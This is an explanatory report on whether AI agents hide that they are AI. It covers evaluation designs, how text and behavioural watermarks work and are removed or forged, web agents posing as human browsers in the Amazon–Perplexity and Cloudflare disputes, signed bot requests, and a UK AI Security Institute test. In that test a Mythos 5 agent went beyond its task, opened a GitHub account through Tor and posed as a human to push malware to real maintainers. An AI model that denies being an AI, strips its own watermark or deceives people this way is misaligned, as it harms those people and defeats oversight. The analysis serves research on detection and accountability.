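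An agent that hides that it is an AI in order to gain something should lie mainly when the shop refuses AIs. A useful further check would be to offer AIs a discount. An agent that says whatever gets it the best deal should then say it is an AI, while one that is simply playing Jane should stay in character.

This comparison still can't distinguish role-play from obedience, because neither depends on the shop's terms. For that, the researchers would also have to run the test without the persona, and without any order to hide. In the pure cases, the results should look like this:

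| Cause of the denial | Without the persona | Without the order to hide | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Denial stops | Denial continues | Denial continues |
| Following an order | Denial continues | Denial stops | Denial continues |
| Concealment for gain | Denial continues | Denial continues | Denial stops |

Real models will probably mix these causes, so researchers should expect rates to shift but not fall to zero. A harder problem in interpreting the result is that a rule against AI buyers does more than penalize an agent for admitting it is an AI. An agent might take the rule as a request to leave, and become more honest. Or it might reason that its operator wants the ticket, that only people can buy one, and that it therefore has the operator's tacit permission to pose as a person. That last case is hard to classify as either obedience or concealment for gain,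 because the gain is the operator's. Telling the agent in every version of the test that it may come back without a ticket would weaken this excuse, though perhaps not remove it.

The model may also notice that it is being tested and change its answers. This problem is growing, as Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions of being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Running enough trials is much less of an obstacle, since *RealityTest* graded more than 1.7 million answers. Because wording mattered so much in that study, each version of the test should use the same set of questions.

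None of these studies varies the penalty for admitting to being an AI while keeping the instructions fixed. *RealityTest* comes closest. The models it tested disclosed substantially less in scenarios built around deception, such as financial scams, than in customer service, although neither set of prompts mentioned disclosure. But the role changed along with the stakes, so the models may have disclosed less because a scammer has more to lose by admitting to being an AI, or because they were imitating how fraudsters talk.

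There is therefore little evidence that the models had their own motive to hide that they were AI. In some tests, people explicitly told them to hide it. In others, people only gave the model a false persona, which it kept up with no apparent benefit to itself. GPT-4 did have something at stake in its run, but nobody compared this with a run where it didn't.

A better test would also vary who asks the agent whether it is an AI. If an agent lied to its operator as well as to the ticket clerk, without being told to and only when the truth would get it shut down, that would be much stronger evidence of a motive of its own. Such a test would still miss browser agents that never declare themselves because nobody asks, and it would reveal little about an agent that makes up whole human identities, as one did in a live test in July 2026.

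## Watermarks in text, images and agent behaviour

A watermark can reveal that an AI wrote something without anyone having to ask the AI. An agent that tells a ticket clerk it is human might still send emails that its provider could recognise by their watermark. The provider's software adds the watermark as the model writes, using a secret key that the agent normally can't see. Lying doesn't remove the watermark, so the agent would have to damage it afterwards to avoid detection.

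### Counting green tokens

In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published an influential method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software called a sampler picks one. Before the sampler picks, Kirchenbauer's method uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists change with each token and look random to anyone without the key.

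A detector that has the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, unmarked text should land on it about that often by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detection score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, roughly how far the count tends to vary by chance.

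Suppose the green list is a quarter of the vocabulary and the text has 200 tokens. By chance, about 50 of them would be green, give or take 6. If 100 are green, z is about 8.2, which is too high to plausibly be luck. If 60 are green, z is about 1.6, which plenty of human writing would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should pass only about three times in 100,000.

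The formula also gives shorter texts lower scores. If half the tokens are green, z is 8.2 for 200 tokens but 4.1 for 50 and only 2.6 for 20. Mixing marked text with human writing lowers the score too. If an editor puts those 200 marked tokens into an article with 800 tokens of human writing, the whole article should have about 300 green tokens, compared with 250 expected by chance. Its score is 3.7, just under the threshold, even though the marked words are unchanged.

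Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length. If the model gives "Paris" a probability close to 1 as the next word, a small push towards green tokens won't change its output. This makes agents' writing harder to watermark, because much of it is code, forms and commands, where there may be only one correct next token.

### SynthID and Claude's watermark

SynthID is probably the most widely used watermark. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a family of systems for images, video, audio and text. Google DeepMind designed it so that a detector can still find the signal after someone crops, compresses, filters or screenshots a file. The text version works somewhat differently from green lists. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, with secret scores deciding each match. The winning tokens tend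 to have high scores, and the detector looks for that tendency.

Google DeepMind's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Gemini's text has carried the watermark since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened a SynthID detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Anyone can upload an image, video or audio file. More than 180 billion pieces of content, including some from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, already carried the watermark, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that SynthID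 would soon cover Apple's models too.

At launch the detector covered four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so a clean scan doesn't prove that a person made the file. A public detector helps people check pictures, but someone trying to remove a watermark can also use it to check whether they have succeeded. Google bars bulk queries, which presumably makes that harder.

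Google treats the hidden watermark as more important than the visible one. In August 2026, it began letting users remove the visible watermark from their AI content while keeping the hidden SynthID watermark in place (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Anyone viewing an image without the visible mark therefore needs the detector to find the watermark.

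According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 mark the text they generate worldwide, including for developers who build agents on them. The company is adding the mark to older models too. Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) explains that the signal is in "low-stakes" word choices and uses no hidden characters. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's marking, by contrast, focused on images and audio.

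Claude's watermark remains when someone copies and pastes the text, and Anthropic expects it to survive some editing. It may not be detectable in text that is very short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing. It can also appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. For one older model, Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain sampling settings, which developers often do for reasons unrelated to watermarks.

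Even an intact watermark indicates only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not which of the many agents running on Claude produced the text.

### What Article 50 requires

Text watermarks have spread recently mainly because of European law. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

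The Act requires the marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider whose watermark disappears when somebody paraphrases the text may still comply if a more robust watermark wasn't feasible.

A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, adds some detail to the Act. According to Search Engine Journal, signatories are generally expected to use two separate marks, because no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements. These could usually be a watermark and a signed record attached to the file. Text typed into a chat window or a web form has no file, so a watermark alone is enough under the code. Agents write a great deal of this less protected text.

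The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 exempt translation, grammar correction and spellchecking from the duty, although Claude may mark its translations anyway. A mark in a translated letter therefore does not mean the sender had to label it. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that Anthropic's policy is narrower than the coverage of it suggested.

### A limit on every watermark

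How robust a watermark can feasibly be is partly a mathematical question. Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues addressed it in *Watermarks in the Sand*, which first appeared in 2023. They call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

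1. The attacker can judge whether an output is a good response to the original request.
2. The attacker can alter an output with a reasonable chance of keeping it good, and enough such alterations could lead from one good response to almost any other.

The conclusion applies to every watermarking scheme that meets these conditions, including schemes not yet invented. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or which scheme the provider uses.

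Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since better models are better judges and editors. They argued that an attacker with a weaker model than the marked one could already satisfy them, because judging an essay is usually easier than writing it. Their argument does not require the attacker to use models from the company that added the mark.

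Some outputs fit the theorem's assumptions badly. A long proof may have few good variants, and a weak judge might not detect that a small change has broken it. The hardest work of the best models may therefore be hard to alter without damaging it, at least for a while. But a proof with few good variants also leaves few choices in which to hide a signal, so the assumptions tend to fail where watermarks are weak anyway.

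The usual reply is that a practical watermark only has to survive casual removal. The theorem doesn't rule that out, because a scheme can resist a fixed list of common edits without being strong. Some evidence supports the reply. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues retested their own watermark and found that, even after people had paraphrased the text heavily, the detector could identify it from about 800 tokens on average, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Most people who post AI text have no reason to paraphrase it that heavily. A fragile mark may therefore be good enough for labelling most AI content.

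That reply is weaker for agents, because what counts as casual depends on effort, and an agent can do in seconds what would take a person an afternoon. According to the software firm NineTwoThree, Anthropic accepts that a full rewrite removes Claude's watermark, and says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person replaces every word, but text rewritten by a second AI is still AI-generated.

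### How often removal works

Most studies of watermark removal published in 2025 favour the remover. In *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking*, Yixin Cheng and colleagues reported a success rate of nearly 100% against seven recent text watermarks, at a cost of 88 cents per million tokens. A million tokens is about the length of several novels, so the cost is unlikely to deter anyone.

Images gave similar results. The winners of a watermark-removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference reported in 2025 that they had removed 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible effect on the pictures. *UnMarker*, by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, targeted watermarks that change an image's structure, which are harder to remove. It lowered the best detection rate among these to 43% and left the pictures in better condition than earlier removal tools had.

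None of these figures is for Claude's watermark, which came later. They also come from people who set out to break watermarks and measured quality largely with automatic scores. Those scores are reasonable for a holiday photo, but a contract rewritten to remove a watermark could score well and still have a missing condition or a wrong date. Removal may therefore do more damage to the kind of documents that agents handle for businesses.

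Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (ICML 2024) that an attacker could forge or remove leading text watermarks for under $50, succeeding more than 80% of the time on average. By forging a watermark, an agent or its operator could make the agent's text appear to come from somebody else's model. Investigators who trust the watermark would then start with the wrong provider.

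### Signals in what an agent does

A text watermark misses most of an agent's activity, so several research groups have tried putting the signal in the activity itself, as a *behavioural watermark*. Four recent designs differ in where they put the signal and whom they guard against.

| Design | Where the signal sits | What it has to survive | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Guide | Which kinds of action the agent picks | Nothing tested | A platform that sees the actions and has the key |
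| AgentMark | How software picks among the agent's options | Missing log entries | Someone with the key and detailed logs |
| LoRo-Mark | Actions that follow the owner's secret test requests | A reseller who edits what customers see | The agent's owner |
| DASMark | The wording of the agent's stated decisions | Edits to the transcript | Someone with the transcript and a trained detector |

*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the simplest, and is close to the green-list method. It simulated social media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment, browse or download. In each round the agent gave each action a probability, and the software raised the probabilities of a secretly chosen group of actions. The detector counted how often the agent had picked an action from that group and calculated the same z-score as for text.

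Over 50 rounds, marked agents averaged scores between 4.2 and 4.7, and unmarked agents stayed below 1.5. A score of 4.5 corresponds to 41 favoured choices out of 50, compared with 25 expected by chance, so the mark heavily influences what the agent does. The detection threshold was 2, which unmarked agents would pass about 2% of the time, so a platform that checked a million of them could expect about 20,000 false alarms. The experiment included no attempt to remove the mark.

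*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's next design, which does not push the agent toward particular options. The agent again lists its options with a probability for each, and the software uses the secret key to make the random choice among them. Over many steps, each option comes up as often as the agent's own probabilities imply, but anyone with the key can read a hidden ID from the sequence of choices. Each step carries little information, about 1.2 bits in simulated household tasks and half a bit in tasks using online tools.

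In the household tasks, agents succeeded 89.5% of the time without a watermark, 89.3% with AgentMark and 78.8% with a method that biases choices. Two rival groups got worse results for AgentMark when they tested it against their own designs. In one set of customer-service tasks for a shop, AgentMark lowered agents' average success rate from 66% to 39%. Each group had a reason to want its own design to perform best, so it is uncertain how much AgentMark reduces success rates.

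AgentMark includes enough redundancy to recover the ID when some steps are missing from the log, but it was not designed for cases where someone is trying to hide. In a test, rewording the agent's observations without changing their meaning, as might happen if someone had to reconstruct a log, reduced the share of steps whose hidden bits came out the same from 100% to 17%. The design also relies on the marked agent to report its own probabilities, which makes sense if the agent is cooperative but is questionable if the agent is the suspect.

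*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to help a company show that someone else is reselling its agent under another name. It leaves the agent's ordinary behaviour unchanged. The owner sends the suspected copy a request that looks normal but contains a cryptographic code in details such as a budget or a date. Software around the model recognises the code and makes the agent take a sequence of actions that encodes a copyright message. None of 10,000 ordinary requests triggered this response.

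The message has 104 bits, and by default the sequence repeats it three times over 52 steps. When a reseller replaced 5% of the steps, the owner always recovered the message. Recovery fell to 88% with 10% of the steps replaced, to 34% with 20% replaced, and to zero with half replaced. The fall is steep partly because the owner needs every bit to be right. Repeating the message seven times raised recovery to 91% with 20% of the steps replaced, but it lengthened the sequence to 122 steps, and recovery with half the steps replaced was still under 1%.

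LoRo-Mark wouldn't help a website work out which agent had attacked it. The attack would contain no watermark, because the attacker's instructions wouldn't include the owner's code. To check for the watermark, someone would have to already suspect a particular agent and still be able to send it requests.

The newest of the four, DASMark, puts its signal in the short statements of intent that many agents write before using a tool, such as "Check the customer's account". In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write these statements in two subtly different styles. The order of the styles in each pair of statements encodes one bit of the agent's ID. The actions don't change, so the mark has little effect on the agent's work. But a website that receives only clicks, not the statements, would need the transcript to find the ID.

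Zhong and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of robustness. They disturbed the transcripts in three ways and measured the share of hidden bits each method still recovered correctly. The figures below are averages over three kinds of customer-service and sales tasks.

| Method | Undisturbed | Rewritten | Words deleted | Synonyms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token watermark | 90.8% | 68.1% | 72.1% | 80.1% |
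| AgentMark | 100% | 46.0% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| DASMark | 94.8% | 73.6% | 79.1% | 83.1% |

Guessing would get half the bits right, so 73.6% is only 23.6 points better than chance. In the telecom tasks, rewriting reduced DASMark's score to 58%, which is close to chance. AgentMark's scores below 50% presumably mean that its detector often recovered no bits. AgentMark was also tested under conditions it wasn't designed for.

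These were generic edits. Zhong and colleagues left the harder case, an adversary who knows about DASMark and targets it, for later work, along with attempts to forge an agent's identity. It is therefore unknown how well any of the four designs would withstand a capable agent trying to remove its own mark.

### Who removes the mark?

In the studies of text and images, researchers remove the watermark, playing a user who wants to pass off AI content as something else. In LoRo-Mark, the remover is a business rival. AgentMark has no hostile remover, only incomplete logs, and in DASMark the remover could be anyone able to edit a transcript. None of these studies shows a marked model removing its own watermark unprompted. People chose the target, built the tool and decided what counted as success. The high removal rates therefore show that an agent with the right tools could remove a watermark,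 but they are not evidence that it would want to.

An agent can judge its own work as well as almost anyone, so it easily meets the first assumption of the impossibility theorem. Unlike these outsiders, though, it can't remove the watermark just by rewriting the text itself, because the provider's sampler marks the new version too. It would need help from something the provider doesn't mark, and asking for that help would normally leave a trace in the transcript. A watermark that is weak against a person with two models may therefore be harder for one agent working alone to remove.

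The agent would also have to know about the mark. That is no longer difficult, since providers announce their watermarks publicly. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no 'silver bullet'* reports that Claude, when asked about the subject by a journalist, said that paraphrasing can often defeat text watermarks but that watermarking was worth doing. A chat answer is poor evidence of how a model would act if a watermark kept it from finishing a task, but this one does show that a model whose output is watermarked can know that watermarks are removable.

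Ordinary editing can also damage a watermark, so an investigator can't infer that an agent was hiding just because its text lacks the watermark it should have.

Researchers could adapt the concert-ticket test to tell ordinary editing from evasion. An agent would write a report for a website and have access to an editing tool whose output has no watermark. In some runs it would learn that the site deletes watermarked text, and in others that the site accepts it. If the agent used the tool much more when the watermark would get the report deleted, that would be some evidence that it meant to remove the watermark, especially if the operator had told it to leave the watermark in place.

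## Web agents that pass as human visitors

An agent that shops or fills in forms writes very little text that could carry a watermark, so a website has to recognise it from the requests it sends. Those requests often look like a customer's, because the agent uses the customer's account and sometimes the customer's own computer. The companies that build such agents could label the requests, but they have a reason not to, because a website that can recognise an agent can also block it.

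### How websites tell visitors apart

The user-agent string is the easiest clue for a site to read and for a visitor to fake. Reputable companies use it to name their *crawlers*, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. A site can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a public file called robots.txt, but nothing forces a crawler to use its real name or obey the file.

Sites therefore also check where a request comes from. Few people browse from a data centre, so a request from one looks more suspicious than a request from a home connection. A site can also look at the browser's settings, the account's history and the visitor's behaviour. For example, no person opens 200 product pages in a minute. If the site still can't tell whether the visitor is human, it may show a CAPTCHA.

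These checks work best against bots that act in bulk, so they work less well against an agent that buys one pair of shoes. Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant that is particularly hard to tell from its user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions, which the browser on the user's computer carries out. The shop therefore receives requests only from its customer's machine.

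Other agents run on a company's servers. Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September 2026, works this way, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

| Visitor | Where its requests come from | Account it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Their own connection | Their own |
| Agent in the user's browser (Comet) | The user's connection | The user's |
| Agent in the cloud (Muse) | The company's servers | The user's, if the user supplies the login |
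| Crawler | The company's servers | Usually none |

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon objected to Perplexity's agents before Comet came out. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had earlier run shopping agents through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and had agreed to stop unless the two companies could settle on terms. Amazon wrote that with Comet, Perplexity had broken that agreement and was sending agents into customers' own accounts without telling Amazon.

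Amazon sued four days later. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet's agent out of customer accounts, and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours. Amazon also accuses a Perplexity executive of falsely claiming that Comet wasn't "agentic", which contradicted Perplexity's marketing.

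Amazon also alleges that Comet passed its agent off as Google's Chrome. But Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome and would resemble it unless Perplexity added a label. If Amazon's account is right, the update is much better evidence of intent than this resemblance.

According to the extract in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon wanted Perplexity to be open about using an agent in Amazon's store and to respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent did there. The first demand would help Amazon enforce the second. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), notes that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block its Assistant. By then Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome, so Perplexity could expect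 Amazon to block the Assistant if it was labeled honestly.

Perplexity replied in a blog post titled *Bullying is Not Innovation*, arguing that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the same permissions as the user, which would mean the agent has no separate identity to declare. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity had itself described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

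Perplexity's argument is a decent reason why a customer should be free to use an agent, but a weaker reason for not telling the shop about it. A personal assistant who shops for their employer also has the employer's permission, and the shop can still ask who they are. However, Amazon has a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells its own shopping assistants, and TechSpot puts its advertising revenue at $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its total revenue. Advertisers get little benefit from an agent that goes straight to the product a customer asked for.

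### What the courts decided

Amazon sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding of "strong evidence" that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but not Amazon's. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused Perplexity's request that Amazon put up a $1 billion bond.

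The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers either, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's directly, which left the customer as the one who had. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

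The court kept its ruling narrow. It doesn't cover other laws or other agent designs, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to enforce its own terms of service. The court also didn't decide whether an agent has to identify itself. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what the decision means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now go after them instead.

The ruling may also have made agents harder to spot. Ropes & Gray advise developers that they run less risk under the anti-hacking law if the user's own device contacts the website. The advice is legally sensible, but it favours the design in which an agent's requests look most like its user's.

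Amazon asked a larger panel of judges to rehear the appeal. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the behavior of its own servers. The August ruling depended on that behavior, so a finding that the servers contacted Amazon directly would undermine the ruling.

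Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before. It complained that Meta never said Muse would visit the store and that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon had asked Meta to leave the store out of Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, as it had recognised Comet a year earlier, so an agent that doesn't declare itself can still be detected. Amazon may have missed other agents, however.

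Comet splits the operator's role between the customer, who decides what to buy, and Perplexity, which decides how the agent presents itself. The alleged update of August 2025 looks a bit like the concert-ticket test, because Amazon made being recognised more of a disadvantage and the software changed within a day, but people at Perplexity made that change. Nothing in the published allegations suggests that the model behind the Assistant chose to hide, or even that it had information about the user-agent string the browser was sending.

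### A dispute about whose bot it was

Perplexity had already faced a similar accusation about its crawlers. On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare, which screens traffic for millions of websites, alleged that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity switched to an undeclared crawler. Cloudflare said this crawler posed as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It put the crawler's traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million for the declared bots.

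Cloudflare also set up new test websites that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay away, and then asked Perplexity's search engine what was on them. Perplexity gave detailed answers. When Cloudflare ran the same test with ChatGPT, OpenAI's bot read the ban and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity replied that the 3 to 6 million requests Cloudflare had blamed on it came from Browserbase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it accounted for fewer than 45,000 of Browserbase's requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it isn't crawling, so bans on crawlers shouldn't apply.

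The reply could be right about the volume, which outsiders can't easily check. It explains the test less well, because a user's question is a reason to fetch a page but doesn't explain why the request would arrive under Chrome's name. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against bots. Still, the argument about Browserbase shows that anonymous traffic can hurt operators themselves. If requests carry no reliable name, a wrongly accused company will struggle to prove its innocence.

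### Disguises in both directions

It is still unusual for web agents to identify themselves to websites. The 2025 AI Agent Index found almost as many products that looked like a person using Chrome as products that gave websites a stable name and address to check. Some other bots pose as well-known agents.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Cequence found both kinds of disguise in its customers' traffic in autumn 2026. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page, and all failed. They were *credential stuffing*, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The impostor made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

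The attackers presumably chose the name because they thought the marketplace would be lenient towards that agent. If so, accepting declared agents without verifying their identity encourages this kind of abuse, and each attack gives site operators another reason to block the genuine agents.

In September, a large telecoms company began to see unfamiliar automated visits from something that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The visits began one day after a big consumer platform released its own personal agent, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitor signed in to customers' accounts, looked at bills and put phones and other devices in shopping carts. Pogorelec doesn't name the agent. The description would fit Muse, but that is only a guess from the timing.

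A browser update exposed the agent. The telecoms company's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while the agent's traffic went from almost none on that version to about 98% in 48 hours, as would happen if one operator had updated a whole fleet of browsers at once. Cequence's system classed more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the company let the agent continue under monitoring.

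Cequence sells bot detection, so it stands to profit from its advice to judge visitors by what they do, whatever name they give. The advice still seems sound for catching attackers. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products, while about one in seven booked, bought, sold, signed in or managed an account. A site could leave the first group alone and check the second more carefully. But a site can learn little from behaviour about who is responsible for an agent, and watching for a mass browser update works only if many copies of the agent visit the same site.

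### How an agent can sign its requests

Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare helped develop, is meant to replace the copyable name with a credential. It works like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to sign some details of the request, including the name of the site it is going to and the time when the signature expires. It sends the signature along with the request, and says where to find the public key.
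3. The site, or a company that screens the site's traffic, gets the public key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. If it does, the site applies whatever rule it has for that operator. It might let the agent in, limit it, charge it or turn it away.

The signature covers the site's name and soon expires, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or for long. If the popular agent in Cequence's October case had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have rejected the 414,210 fakes for lacking a valid signature. Signatures would also help with a dispute like the one over Browserbase, but only for signed traffic.

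A valid signature proves that whoever sent the request could sign with a particular private key. It normally doesn't show which user the agent is working for, or which of thousands of sessions sent the request. It also isn't evidence that the agent's instructions are honest, since an agent hijacked by a prompt injection still signs its requests. The operator may be dishonest too, because anyone can register a domain for a few dollars and publish a key on it. Linking the key to an accountable person or company requires something else, such as a registry.

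A missing signature proves even less, since the visitor could be a person, an agent whose operator doesn't sign, or an agent that normally signs but has switched to another browser. Sites could safely assume that unsigned visitors are human only if nearly all agents signed. Treating unsigned visitors as suspect would inconvenience nearly all of a site's human customers.

An agent's operator can guard a signing key on its own servers, but a key that comes with a browser like Comet on millions of home computers won't stay secret for long. The operator would instead have to sign each request remotely or give every user a separate key, and separate keys could let websites track individual customers.

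Companies that screen traffic have adopted Web Bot Auth faster than companies that build agents. Cloudflare and Akamai, two of the largest screening companies, support it, as does Amazon's cloud division. In October 2025, Amazon also began offering signed requests to developers who run browser agents on its servers, and Visa based a scheme for shopping agents on Web Bot Auth. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on it. Browserbase was among the first to sign requests, in August 2025, but ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products in the 2025 index that signed them.

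### What an operator gets for being open

Signing is easy for an operator, so the low take-up probably has more to do with the benefits, which at Amazon have so far been small. ChatGPT Agent's signature makes it the most identifiable product in the index, and according to TechSpot, Amazon is working to block OpenAI's agents as well as Google's. An operator watching this would learn that identifying its agent makes the agent easier to refuse. The harmless task in the earlier worked example presents the same situation.

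Sites could reward agents for identifying themselves by letting signed agents skip the CAPTCHA or giving them faster access to product data, but some sites won't want to. A shop that earns money from advertising loses revenue by admitting an agent that ignores the adverts, even if the agent identifies itself. A publisher may likewise not want to admit a bot that summarises its articles. A better credential won't resolve these conflicts between the site's interests and those of the agent's operator.

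In September 2026, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails that claimed to come from autonomous AI agents, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first sender, which signed itself Tenner, said it was an instance of Claude with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. It reported that CAPTCHAs, distrust of its data-centre address and rules about new accounts had stopped it on many websites, and that it never got far enough to have its identity checked. It also said that a bot that wants to be labelled has no channel for doing so.

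Tenner complained that sites refused it in the same way whether or not it declared itself, and concluded that every incentive pointed towards concealment. That doesn't quite follow. If sites treat declared and undeclared bots alike, an agent gains only by passing for a person, not by merely staying silent.

It is uncertain how much of this an agent did by itself. One of Schneier's readers suspected that a human was posing as an autonomous AI, and Schneier answered, "Possibly. Both of them read like AI speak." Even if the email is genuine, a person set Tenner's task and gave it three rules, including never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Tenner said it also announced that it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted. It called this one of its three rules, but the rules it had listed didn't require it.

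## The AI Security Institute test of July 2026, where an agent invented identities

In late July 2026, an agent invented several people during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had a transcript of the run, so there is much less doubt that an agent was responsible than there is about the emails to Schneier, which a person may have written. In its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

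### How the institute set up the test

The institute was measuring how well AI models can break into computer networks. It used two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practice attacks, and gave each agent a challenge to solve there, such as finding a protected piece of data. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The institute switched off the filters that providers use to block misuse and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. Both choices were normal in its cyber tests at the time, and they meant that an agent could reach real people without having to escape from anything.

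In 10 of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so the table is a poor guide to how often models do this. Most people also cannot use Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

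### One agent, several people

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried the approaches its instructions allowed, and failed. It then chose an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, apparently mistakenly believing that the project was part of the test. The project's maintainers were real people with no connection to the institute. The agent set out to get them to accept a code change containing malware.

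The agent needed an identity to submit the change. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's analysis of the run, reports that the agent opened a GitHub account through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It then emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user.

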